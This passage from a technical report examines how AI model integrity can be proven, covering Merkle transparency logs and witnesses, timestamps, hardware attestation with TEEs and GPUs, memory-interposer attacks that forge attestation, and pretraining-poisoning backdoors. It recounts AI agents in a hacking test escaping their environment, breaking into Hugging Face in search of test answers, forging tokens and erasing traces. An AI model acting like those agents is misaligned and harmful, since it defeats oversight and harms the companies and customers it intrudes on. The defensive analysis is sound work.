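Such a log stores its entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree. To add an entry, the publisher sends the log a file's digest, the signature, and the certificate or public key. The log appends the entry as a new leaf, computes the new root, and signs that root together with the number of entries. The result is called a signed tree head.

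The log also returns an inclusion proof, the helper digests needed to compute the root from the new entry. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, the proof contains 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. The publisher stores the proof next to the signature, and users can check it without contacting the log.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that yesterday's entries are still there. For that, a reader needs a consistency proof, which connects an older tree head with a newer one. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Write N1-4 for the digest that commits to the first four entries, N56 for the next two and N78 for the last two. The two roots are:

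```
yesterday   H(N1-4, N56)
today       H(N1-4, H(N56, N78))
```

The log supplies these three digests. A reader who kept yesterday's tree head computes both roots and compares them with the signed ones. If the operator had changed entry 3 overnight, no single value of N1-4 would give both roots without a hash collision. Even for a billion entries, this proof takes at most 31 digests.

### One log, two histories

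Suppose the thief bribes the log's operator to equivocate, which means showing different versions of the log to different people. The operator keeps two trees that share their first 1,000 entries. Entry 1,001 is the thief's signature in the tree shown to the victim and something harmless in the public tree, which everyone else sees. The operator signs both tree heads, and all the proofs verify within each tree. The publisher could read the public tree for years without finding the false entry.

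No consistency proof can connect the two trees. If the victim and the publisher compared their tree heads for 1,001 entries, they would find two different roots, both signed by the operator, which would be conclusive evidence against him. But a customer and a publisher seldom have a reason to compare tree heads.

A witness is an independent party that compares the log's tree heads for users. It keeps the latest tree head it has accepted. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. Users' tools then reject any tree head with too few countersignatures.

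The number of countersignatures a tool should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat by signing two conflicting histories. If there are *n* witnesses and each history needs *k* countersignatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required countersignatures, at least one witness has to cheat. Requiring four raises that to three, but the log then stops whenever two witnesses are offline. If only two were required, the operator could show each history to a different pair of witnesses, and none of them would have to cheat.

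A company can have outsiders witness a private log of its change records without showing them the contents, because a witness sees only the root, the number of entries and a few digests. If the company later alters an old approval, it can't produce a consistency proof from the tree head that the witnesses hold. A valid proof doesn't show that the original approval was genuine or that the company logged everything. If an engineer edits a live prompt without logging the change, the proof won't reveal it.

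### Somebody has to watch

Witnesses check only that entries are added to the log and never changed or removed, so they would countersign one full of signatures made with stolen credentials. The publisher has to find those signatures by running a monitor that reads every new entry, picks out those made in the publisher's name and compares them with its list of releases.

Even then, the log reveals misuse only after it has happened. Say a thief signs an altered model at 2:00 and a customer verifies and loads it at 2:05. The publisher's hourly monitor raises an alert at 3:00, and an engineer reads it at 8:00. By then the customer has used the altered model for almost six hours. The publisher can announce that users should reject the digest, but the log doesn't record who downloaded the file.

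A waiting period would turn some of this detection into prevention. If customers loaded only models whose entries were at least a day old, the publisher would have a day to object. Urgent fixes would also have to wait a day, and customers would need a reliable place to look for objections. The delay would matter very little for a model that a company spends weeks testing anyway.

### Rekor, Sigstore's public log

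Sigstore runs Rekor, a log of signatures on software and models. It released version 2 on 10 October 2025, and version 1 is in maintenance. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, an upload takes a few seconds because the log adds entries in batches. Sigstore periodically starts a new log at a new address and freezes the old one. At launch, it planned to keep version 1 open to new entries and promised a year's notice before closing it. A publisher therefore has to watch every log its users' tools still accept, since a thief can use one that nobody is watching.

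Version 2 has no search index, so a monitor has to read all the entries. Sigstore recommends rekor-monitor for this, and the OpenSSF funded the work that made it compatible with version 2. Sigstore also plans a separate index whose answers users can verify. With an ordinary index, whoever ran it could leave out an entry.

Built-in witnessing was the main security improvement Sigstore promised for version 2, but it wasn't available at launch. The release notes for version 2.0.1, from 10 November 2025, include "Enable log witnessing". They don't establish how many witnesses countersign the public log or whether users' tools require those countersignatures, and both affect how well witnessing prevents the log from showing different histories to different users.

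NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that every signature made through Sigstore's login-based method enters the log, so it "cannot be produced and then hidden". That holds only if users' tools reject signatures without a log proof. Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign on their own computer without logging the signature, and a tool that checks only the key will accept it. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, uploads signatures to the log by default, but Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* also describes an option to skip the upload.

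Companies have a legitimate reason to use that option. An entry contains the signer's certificate, which can reveal an employee's e-mail address or the name of an internal project, and nobody can delete it later. Competitors can also see how many releases a company makes and when. The digest reveals nothing about secret weights, but if a company signs an unmodified copy of a public model, anyone with the same files may be able to compute the digest and identify the model. A company that wants to avoid these disclosures can run its own Rekor log and have outsiders witness it.

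Relying on a log also adds a way for releases to fail. Sigstore targets 99.5% availability for the public service, which allows about 44 hours of outages a year. During an outage, publishers can't get new proofs, although users can still check the ones they have.

### SCITT: a log with an admission policy

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general design from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a bill of materials or a test report, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, appends it to a log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

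Several issuers can register statements about the same subject. For example, a model's publisher could register the manifest, an outside laboratory could register its test results, and a year later the publisher could register a withdrawal. A customer who looks up the model would find all three statements, but one who has only the manifest and its receipt would not learn of the withdrawal, because the receipt stays valid and can be checked offline.

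Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency makes dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them. They go too far in suggesting that customers can confirm having a "complete history" of statements about a component. A log can show only that nobody has removed a registered statement. An issuer may have registered an unfavorable statement with a different service, or not at all. The architecture also doesn't specify how the parties notify one another of changes, which a customer with a withdrawn model would need most. Receipts don't have to include consistency proofs, so buyers should ask whether a service provides them.

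The issuer can encrypt the statement, which helps with private models, but must leave information about the issuer and the subject readable so that the service can apply its policy.

The architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists two companion documents that were not yet final. One covers how programs communicate with a service and was with the editors. The other defines receipts for CCF, a Microsoft framework that runs such ledgers on trusted hardware, and was due for a decision on 17 December 2026.

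### Timestamps and anchors

A Sigstore certificate expires soon after signing, so the user's tool has to check that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Version 1 of Rekor supplied a signed time with each proof. In version 2, the signer gets one from a separate timestamp authority, which receives a digest of the signature, adds the current time and signs both.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. Anyone can timestamp an old file today, and the timestamp gives no information about other versions. The issuing authority could also backdate a timestamp, so a user concerned about this can require timestamps from two unrelated authorities.

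A company can get a similar proof by anchoring, which means depositing a digest with somebody it doesn't control. For example, each evening it could compute a Merkle root over the day's manifests, approvals and log entries and send the 32-byte root to its auditor. A year later, it could prove that it had a particular approval on that day by producing the approval and the helper digests, without showing the auditor the other records.

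If outsiders don't trust the auditor, the company can put the root in a transaction on a public blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of the Bitcoin chain, and rewriting an old block would take an enormous amount of computation. The transaction fee doesn't depend on how many records the root covers. The timestamp in a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or more, which seldom matters for a model release.

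A more serious weakness of blockchain anchoring is that the company can anchor two contradictory sets of records on the same evening and later show only the convenient one. To rule this out, the company has to commit in advance to anchoring one root a day from one account, and its customers have to check that it does. A witnessed log deals with the problem more directly.

| Method | What it proves | To whom | What it can reveal about a private model |
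|---|---|---|---|
| Rekor | A signature is in the log | Anyone with the log's public key, though a dishonest operator can deceive them if there are no witnesses | Signer, time, number of releases, digest |
| SCITT | An issuer registered a statement that met the service's policy | Anyone with the service's public key | Issuer and subject, even if the statement is encrypted |
| Trusted timestamp | A digest existed by a certain time | Anyone who trusts the authority | The authority sees the digest and who asked |
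| Deposit with an auditor | A digest existed when the auditor received it | Anyone who trusts the auditor | How often the company deposits |
| Public blockchain | A digest existed before a certain block | Anyone who can read the chain | When the company anchors, and from which account |

### What Hugging Face could prove after the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 27 July, its engineers Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and two colleagues published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

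noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises that account. The engineers recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents got in through a malicious dataset that the hub's own software processed. One stolen credential then gave them administrator rights over several clusters, and a hijacked GitHub application let them write to the company's source code. They also took a key that signs internal login tokens and made tokens of their own, all of which verified. A log of every token the company had issued, stored where the agents couldn't write, would have exposed the forged ones to anybody who compared the two.

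An intruder with this much access might have changed a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made a stronger claim about the company's container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean", than about public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications), where it had found "no evidence of tampering". According to noze, the later account explains that the images and packages matched their expected digests. The company also reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated workflows. noze reports that customer-facing models were not affected but describes no comparison of digests for them.

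The agent's apparent motive makes tampering less likely. Fortune (2026) quotes Carreira as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but this is an inference about behaviour that nobody can check against a file.

The absence of traces is also weaker evidence than it seems. The agents had full control of eleven machines and spent part of their last day cleaning up after themselves, so logs on those machines may be incomplete. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly calls the company's findings bounded. For instance, the finding that the agents wrote nothing to an internal database covers only the machines the company examined.

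| What the company found | How it checked | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Packages and container images unchanged | Comparison with expected digests | Any version whose digest the outsider recorded before 9 July |
| No unauthorised change to source code | Review of commits, branches and workflows | Public code, with a copy from before the breach |
| No evidence of tampering with public models and datasets | Not explained in the 16 July disclosure | Individual files, with earlier copies or digests |
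| No bulk copying from the database | Internal network logs | Nothing |

Some outsiders can already check a model's history themselves. Hugging Face stores each model as a git repository, and a commit ID is a digest that covers the files and all earlier commits. A company that recorded the commit ID of its model in June can check that the history up to that point is intact. SHA-256 digests of the files are a better record, because git still uses SHA-1 by default, an older function with known collisions. This method works one model at a time, and only for models that somebody recorded.

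An outsider's records did confirm one part of the story. The security company HiddenLayer was monitoring public repositories when the agents hid material in two of them on the hub. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer reports that it listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510, with upload times spanning eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. HiddenLayer's copy is valuable because neither Hugging Face nor the agents could edit it, but it contains the agents' tools and stolen files and can't show whether anybody altered a model.

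Hugging Face could have computed a Merkle root over all its public models every night, with one leaf for each model's list of file digests, and had outside witnesses countersign and keep it. For the 2.94 million models in the snapshot that Erfan and colleagues used, each inclusion proof would need 22 digests, or 704 bytes. After the breach, a publisher could have asked for two proofs, one for 8 July and one for 14 July. If both contained the same leaf, the publisher would have known, without having to trust the company, that the stored model had not changed between the two dates.

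Many models would have changed in those six days because their owners updated them. The roots don't show whether an update came from the owner or from an intruder using the hub's credentials. To show that, owners would have to sign each version with a key that the hub doesn't hold. Users would also have to hash what they download, since a compromised hub can store the right file and send them a different one.

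The harm Hugging Face confirmed was that the agents read five customer datasets. No arrangement of digests would have revealed this, because reading a file leaves its digest unchanged.

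## What does hardware-backed attestation add, and when is it feasible?

A log shows what a publisher signed, but a server may be running something else, and an intruder who controls the server also controls what it reports. Hardware attestation removes that control by having a chip produce the report. The chip keeps digests, called measurements, of the software the machine has loaded and signs them with a key that ordinary software on the machine can't read. Someone elsewhere can then check the signed report.

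### A register that software can only extend

The simplest version uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or an equivalent part of the processor. A TPM has registers that software can't overwrite. Short of restarting the machine, software can change the registers used for start-up only by extending them:

new = *H*(old ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined before hashing. In measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece and extends a register with the result before running it. Suppose the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system's kernel have the digests *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, and the register starts at zero. It then takes these values:

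*r*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *m*₁)
*r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂)
*r*₃ = *H*(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

Now an intruder replaces the bootloader with one whose digest is *x*. The firmware is still genuine, so it records *x* before the false bootloader starts, and the register holds *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *x*). The intruder then controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurements he likes, but he can't remove *x* from the register. To get back to *r*₃, he would need a value *y* for which *H*(*H*(*r*₁ ‖ *x*) ‖ *y*) = *r*₃, and finding one is infeasible.

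Everyone has to trust the first code that runs, because no earlier code measures it. The TPM also doesn't block anything by itself. It records a malicious bootloader the same way it records a good one, so someone has to read the record and act on it.

### Who checks the report?

RFC 9334, an IETF document from 2023, names the parties in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The relying party, such as a customer deciding whether to send confidential data, acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the key in the hardware. One organisation can have several of these roles, but if the company that runs the server also runs the verifier, its customers still have to take the company's word.

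To start a check, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random value, called a nonce, so that the machine can't reuse an old report. The chip signs its measurements together with the nonce. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.

Most of the daily work is keeping those reference values current. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the kernel, drivers, inference server and policy-relevant settings among the things that alter the measurements when changed. As with file digests, somebody has to approve the new values before the update arrives.

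### Isolating a model from the machine's administrators

A TPM records what the machine loaded but doesn't protect it afterwards. An administrator can later alter a program in memory without changing the TPM's registers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that adds this protection by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

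On servers, a TEE now usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host system never has. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both can sign a report that contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), all three major cloud providers offer SEV-SNP, and Microsoft and Google also offer TDX. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs are appealing because they separate the party that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data.

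Models run mostly on GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes one such arrangement. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware and drivers encrypt its links to the CPU and to other GPUs. The verifier gets two reports, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's about the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, both reports are bound to the same nonce, which shows that they are fresh. To conclude that the two chips are in the same computer, the verifier also has to trust the measured software in the virtual machine to set up the encrypted connection correctly.

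### The weights need a digest of their own

The first measurement covers what is in the virtual machine when it starts, but weights usually load from disk later. An untouched serving program can therefore load an altered model while the hardware's report shows no problem. For this reason, Tinfoil, a confidential hosting provider, warns in its documentation that weights "need their own integrity commitment".

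One solution is to put the approved digest of the weights into the measured image. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hash doesn't match the digest. Anyone who knows the image then also knows which weights it accepts.

Alternatively, the program can put the digest into the report. TDX and SEV-SNP reports both have a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill. The program could write this value into it:

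*H*(nonce ‖ digest of the weights ‖ public key)

The chip signs the field together with the measurements, and a verifier who knows the three inputs can recompute the field. The public key lets the verifier encrypt a reply that only this program can read. The chip cannot check what the field means, so, as with a provenance record, somebody has to examine the program's code to confirm that it hashes the weights it loads.

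### A decryption key for approved software only

A bank may want to run another firm's secret model on its own servers, close to its customer records. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, the data's owner wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret, and neither wants to have to trust the other parties. The model's owner can deliver encrypted weights and release the key only to software it has approved.

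The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0, sets out rules for this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* described the procedure in September 2026:

1. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence required.
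2. The bank starts the serving software in a TEE, and the software requests the key.
3. The key service replies with a challenge that works only once.
4. The software creates a temporary key pair and obtains a hardware report tied to the challenge and to the temporary public key.
5. The key service compares the report with its own stored copy of the manifest. It can't rely on a manifest sent by the requester, because anybody can write a lenient policy and sign it.
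6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key.

The last step defeats an intruder who forwards a report from somebody else's approved server, because he can't decrypt the key he receives. The software must also renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving and erase the key.

An ordinary signature helps users detect changes to a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from loading the genuine model into altered software. Conditional key release lets the model's owner keep readable weights from altered software, even on a machine that belongs to somebody else, such as a bank. However, the bank could still run a cheaper model and pass off its answers as the expensive one's. The bank's users would need a separate report to detect this.

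The evidence for this specification is thin so far. In the published demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement, but the hardware evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The software passed 91 conformance tests, which the Foundation calls a self-test, and the portable tests don't check GPU evidence cryptographically. The Foundation also warns that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove the key has been erased from memory. NVIDIA documents a similar flow for its own hardware, so the general idea doesn't depend on this specification's success.

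### Vouching for a conversion or a training run

Re-derivation can confirm that a model came from its stated inputs, but only if somebody can repeat the step and get the same bytes. Attestation offers another way, in which the original run produces the evidence. The company in the earlier example turned a fine-tuned model with digest e2d7 into a quantised one with digest 18c6. It could have done this as follows:

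1. The company builds an image that contains the quantising program and little else, and publishes the source code and the image's measurement.
2. It starts the image in a TEE. The program hashes the model as it reads it and gets e2d7.
3. The program quantises the model and hashes the result, 18c6.
4. It puts a hash of both digests, the quantisation settings and a verifier's nonce into the report, which the chip signs.

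A verifier who trusts the chip and has examined the program now knows that this program read the model with digest e2d7 and wrote the model with digest 18c6. This holds even though another processor would have rounded differently, and neither model has to be public. A signed provenance record can contain the same two digests, but the platform's operator could have typed them in.

"Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia" proposes the same for research papers. A researcher packages the analysis, runs it in a confidential virtual machine and collects the attestation report. The standard report measures only the initial image, so the packaged program must add digests of its results and of any data it loads later.

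Training takes longer and may involve several parties who don't trust each other. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for an AI processor from Graphcore. All parties review an attested manifest of the job, and each contributes a random number. The hardware derives the keys for the checkpoints and the final model from all these numbers, so the keys are fresh as long as one party is honest. The parties must agree on the checkpoint to resume an interrupted run, so an insider who can write to the shared storage can't substitute an older one without their consent.

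### Which software is answering?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too large for an iPhone and uses attestation to protect users' data from Apple's own staff. Apple records the measurements of each software release for these servers in a public append-only log and has promised to publish the software images for researchers to examine. Each server's hardware attests to the software it is running and to the server's public key. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks that the server's measurements are in the log and then encrypts the request with that key, so a server running unlisted software cannot read it.

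If Apple only signed its releases, an iPhone could verify what Apple had shipped but not what the server was running. The log makes it hard to send one person's requests to a special version of the software, because that version would first have to appear in the public log. Users still depend heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and operates the log. A researcher can inspect a published software image for hidden code that copies data, but can't inspect the inside of the server's processor.

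*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends attestation to individual answers. One signed statement contains the digest of the weights, including an adapter, and a later one links the model, the inputs and the fixed system prompt to the output. With such statements, outsiders could have checked whether Grok was using the prompts that xAI published. The paper's claim that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them is too strong, since a short input is as easy to guess from its hash as a phone number hashed without a salt.

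### What a valid report leaves open

The attestation report reflects the state at the moment of measurement, so it can't reveal a bit that flips in memory later. To detect that, the serving program has to hash the weights again and request a new report from the chip. The TEE prevents an intruder on the host from replacing the program that does the hashing, but someone still has to schedule the hashing.

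Approved software may also have bugs, or features that nobody considered carefully. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a serving application that can export the weights, which it can still do after attestation. NVIDIA's design disables remote login partly for this reason. When someone discovers a flaw, verifiers have to remove that version's measurement from their lists to prevent a replay.

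Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the chip keeps its key secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack uses a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the processor's security unit, then exploits weak access controls to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version so that a report can show whether a machine has the latest fixes. Anyone who has the seed can compute those keys, so a report from that chip is weak evidence that its firmware is fully updated.

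### A circuit board between the processor and the memory

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | The attestation key for SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory |
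| Battering RAM | Read and write access to SGX memory; false attestation for SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD servers, DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP machine | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that second-hand electronics were enough to carry out WireTap. Battering RAM, a more active attack, uses a board that grounds two address lines while the server is running, so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cell (Keysight, 2025). An attacker can then copy encrypted data between memory locations after the start-up checks have finished.

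In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) only read the memory traffic. They exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. When a program signs something, it goes through its secret key a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed number for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every number in the table, then watched which ones the program fetched. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They also needed control of the operating system, which the server's operator already has, to steer the right data to the memory module they were watching.

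With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that isn't running in any TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which verified at Intel's highest trust level. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running an AI workload with no protection. This attack didn't need a flaw in the GPU, because only the forged CPU report connected the GPU to the CPU.

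The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's earlier reply to WireTap and Battering RAM recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't claim that this mode stops attacks that only read the memory.

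Intel also says in its reply that its memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, list such attackers among the threats that confidential computing addresses, and write that the hardware detects replayed memory. Buyers should rely on Intel's more modest description.

A new generation of processors could encrypt memory differently, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for one unrealistic. Intel's discontinued SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped that method partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues link the change to capacity, since the older method supported 512 megabytes of protected memory and the server version supports a terabyte.

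A locked building is a real obstacle to an attacker who wants to alter a model in a particular data centre. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access, and says that the attack leaves no trace. But the building doesn't stop an attacker who wants to forge attestation reports. He can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key anywhere to forge reports that would satisfy a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip.

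The practical remedy is to accept only particular chips in known places. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors, and Intel notes that platform owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying their platform certificates. TEE Anchor has an organisation endorse its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also concerns assurance about the data centre. These measures reintroduce some trust in the operator, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary, but that trust is narrower. The operator still has to keep attackers with circuit boards away from the servers, though a stolen administrator password is no longer enough to alter the model.

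### What does it cost in speed?

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with and without confidential computing on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs:

| Work | Loss with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, serving software as shipped | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Answering on one GPU, patched software | Within noise in one test; median 1.2% and worst case 6.5% in another |
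| Answering on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% lower throughput |
| Answering on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% lower throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Steps 24% longer |

The calculations themselves are hardly slower. One cost comes from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel:

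extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

For example, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer. The formula gives an added delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that otherwise took 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a bundle removes most of this delay. On another serving program, the larger delay came from the GPU waiting while each new piece of text was copied back to the CPU, and a patch fixed that too.

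The second source of overhead is encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Software can't remove it, so operators can only reduce the traffic. When Asad and Grunseid split a 229-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of eight, the slowdown fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

Loading a model also takes longer. Copying 140 gigabytes of weights to a GPU would take under three seconds at the reported normal speed and between 14 and 40 seconds in confidential mode, depending on which of the two reported speeds for the encrypted path is used. The delay is a nuisance for a service that often switches models, but it doesn't matter for one that runs the same model for weeks.

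The authors work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, and the similar results they cite from NVIDIA also come from an interested party. Their summary puts the training overhead at 10% to 13%, but their own table also shows 24%. They didn't measure how long attestation takes. The pattern does agree with *EnclaveX* (2026), which found that overhead on NVIDIA's older H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and fell as they grew.

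### Where is it practical today?

The case for hardware-backed attestation is strongest when a company serves a model from a rented cloud machine, because the company doesn't control the hardware. Large providers offer attestation, and a well-configured service loses a few per cent of its speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google documents support for H100 GPUs in confidential virtual machines. A company should test its own software before buying, because the difference between a 1% and a 39% slowdown was mostly due to configuration. It also needs people to maintain the reference values, and faults will be harder to diagnose because confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling.

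Running a large training cluster in TEEs is much harder. The 13% slowdown measured on one server would add almost 12 days to a 90-day run, but that figure probably wouldn't hold for a whole cluster. Clusters normally move data straight between the network card and GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through the CPUs over the slow encrypted path, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time that adds. TDX Connect, the Intel feature that Spoczynski and Melara are waiting for, follows a newer standard called TDISP, which would let both network cards and GPUs join the protected area directly. Asad and Grunseid say the necessary support isn't yet available on their system. For now, a developer could use measured boot on every server in the cluster and run short steps, such as filtering a dataset or quantising the finished model, in a TEE.

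Attestation adds little for users on their own computers. Most recent PCs have a TPM, but a compromised PC can display any result, so the user would need a second device to check the report. Verifying the model's signature on a clean machine gives the user much the same assurance. An employer can use TPM reports to block laptops with altered system software from accessing company models. Attestation is harder to rely on for a publisher who wants to hide weights from the computer's owner, because the owner has unlimited physical access to the machine.

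Edge devices, such as cameras and robots that run models locally, have the same exposure, but their manufacturers can build protection into the hardware. In *Tessera* (2026), the manufacturer burns a private key into each chip. The developer encrypts the weights with a separate key, then encrypts that key and the approved application's hash for one device. Another device can't decrypt copied files because it lacks the private key. Tessera encrypts the weights using AES in counter mode, which doesn't detect changes by itself. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, so a device also needs a digest or an authentication code to detect the change. Checking the stored file would still miss faults like those that Horvath and colleagues caused during loading.

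## Which harmful changes pass every integrity check?

Attestation can show that a server loaded the approved bytes, but those bytes may have been harmful before anyone approved them. Harm can also arise later, when software converts the weights or turns the model's output into text. In the cases below, every digest matches, every signature is valid, and the provenance records may be true.

### 250 poisoned documents

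*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports how little poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

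With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Anthropic notes that these backdoors were simple and low-stakes. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

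A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did include post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents in the pretraining data looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix. They stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command. That command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model.

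When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests that contained such a path. If every attempt had the same chance of producing the command, a chance of about 8% would be enough to reach that figure. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

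The number 250 doesn't carry over to this attack, where a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the success rate was 1.4%. Success rose with model size, but nobody has published a test of this attack on a model as large as today's leading ones.

If a publisher collects poisoned pages and signs the dataset, it will pass an integrity check because the data hasn't changed since it was signed. Data provenance still helps, because the publisher can leave out sources it has no reason to trust and, once someone finds the poisoned documents, trace which models were trained on them. Provenance can't identify those documents in advance, and Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent may do, for example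 by requiring a person to confirm risky commands.

### Can an inspection rule out a backdoor?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that in some settings a buyer cannot feasibly find a backdoor by examining the finished model. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

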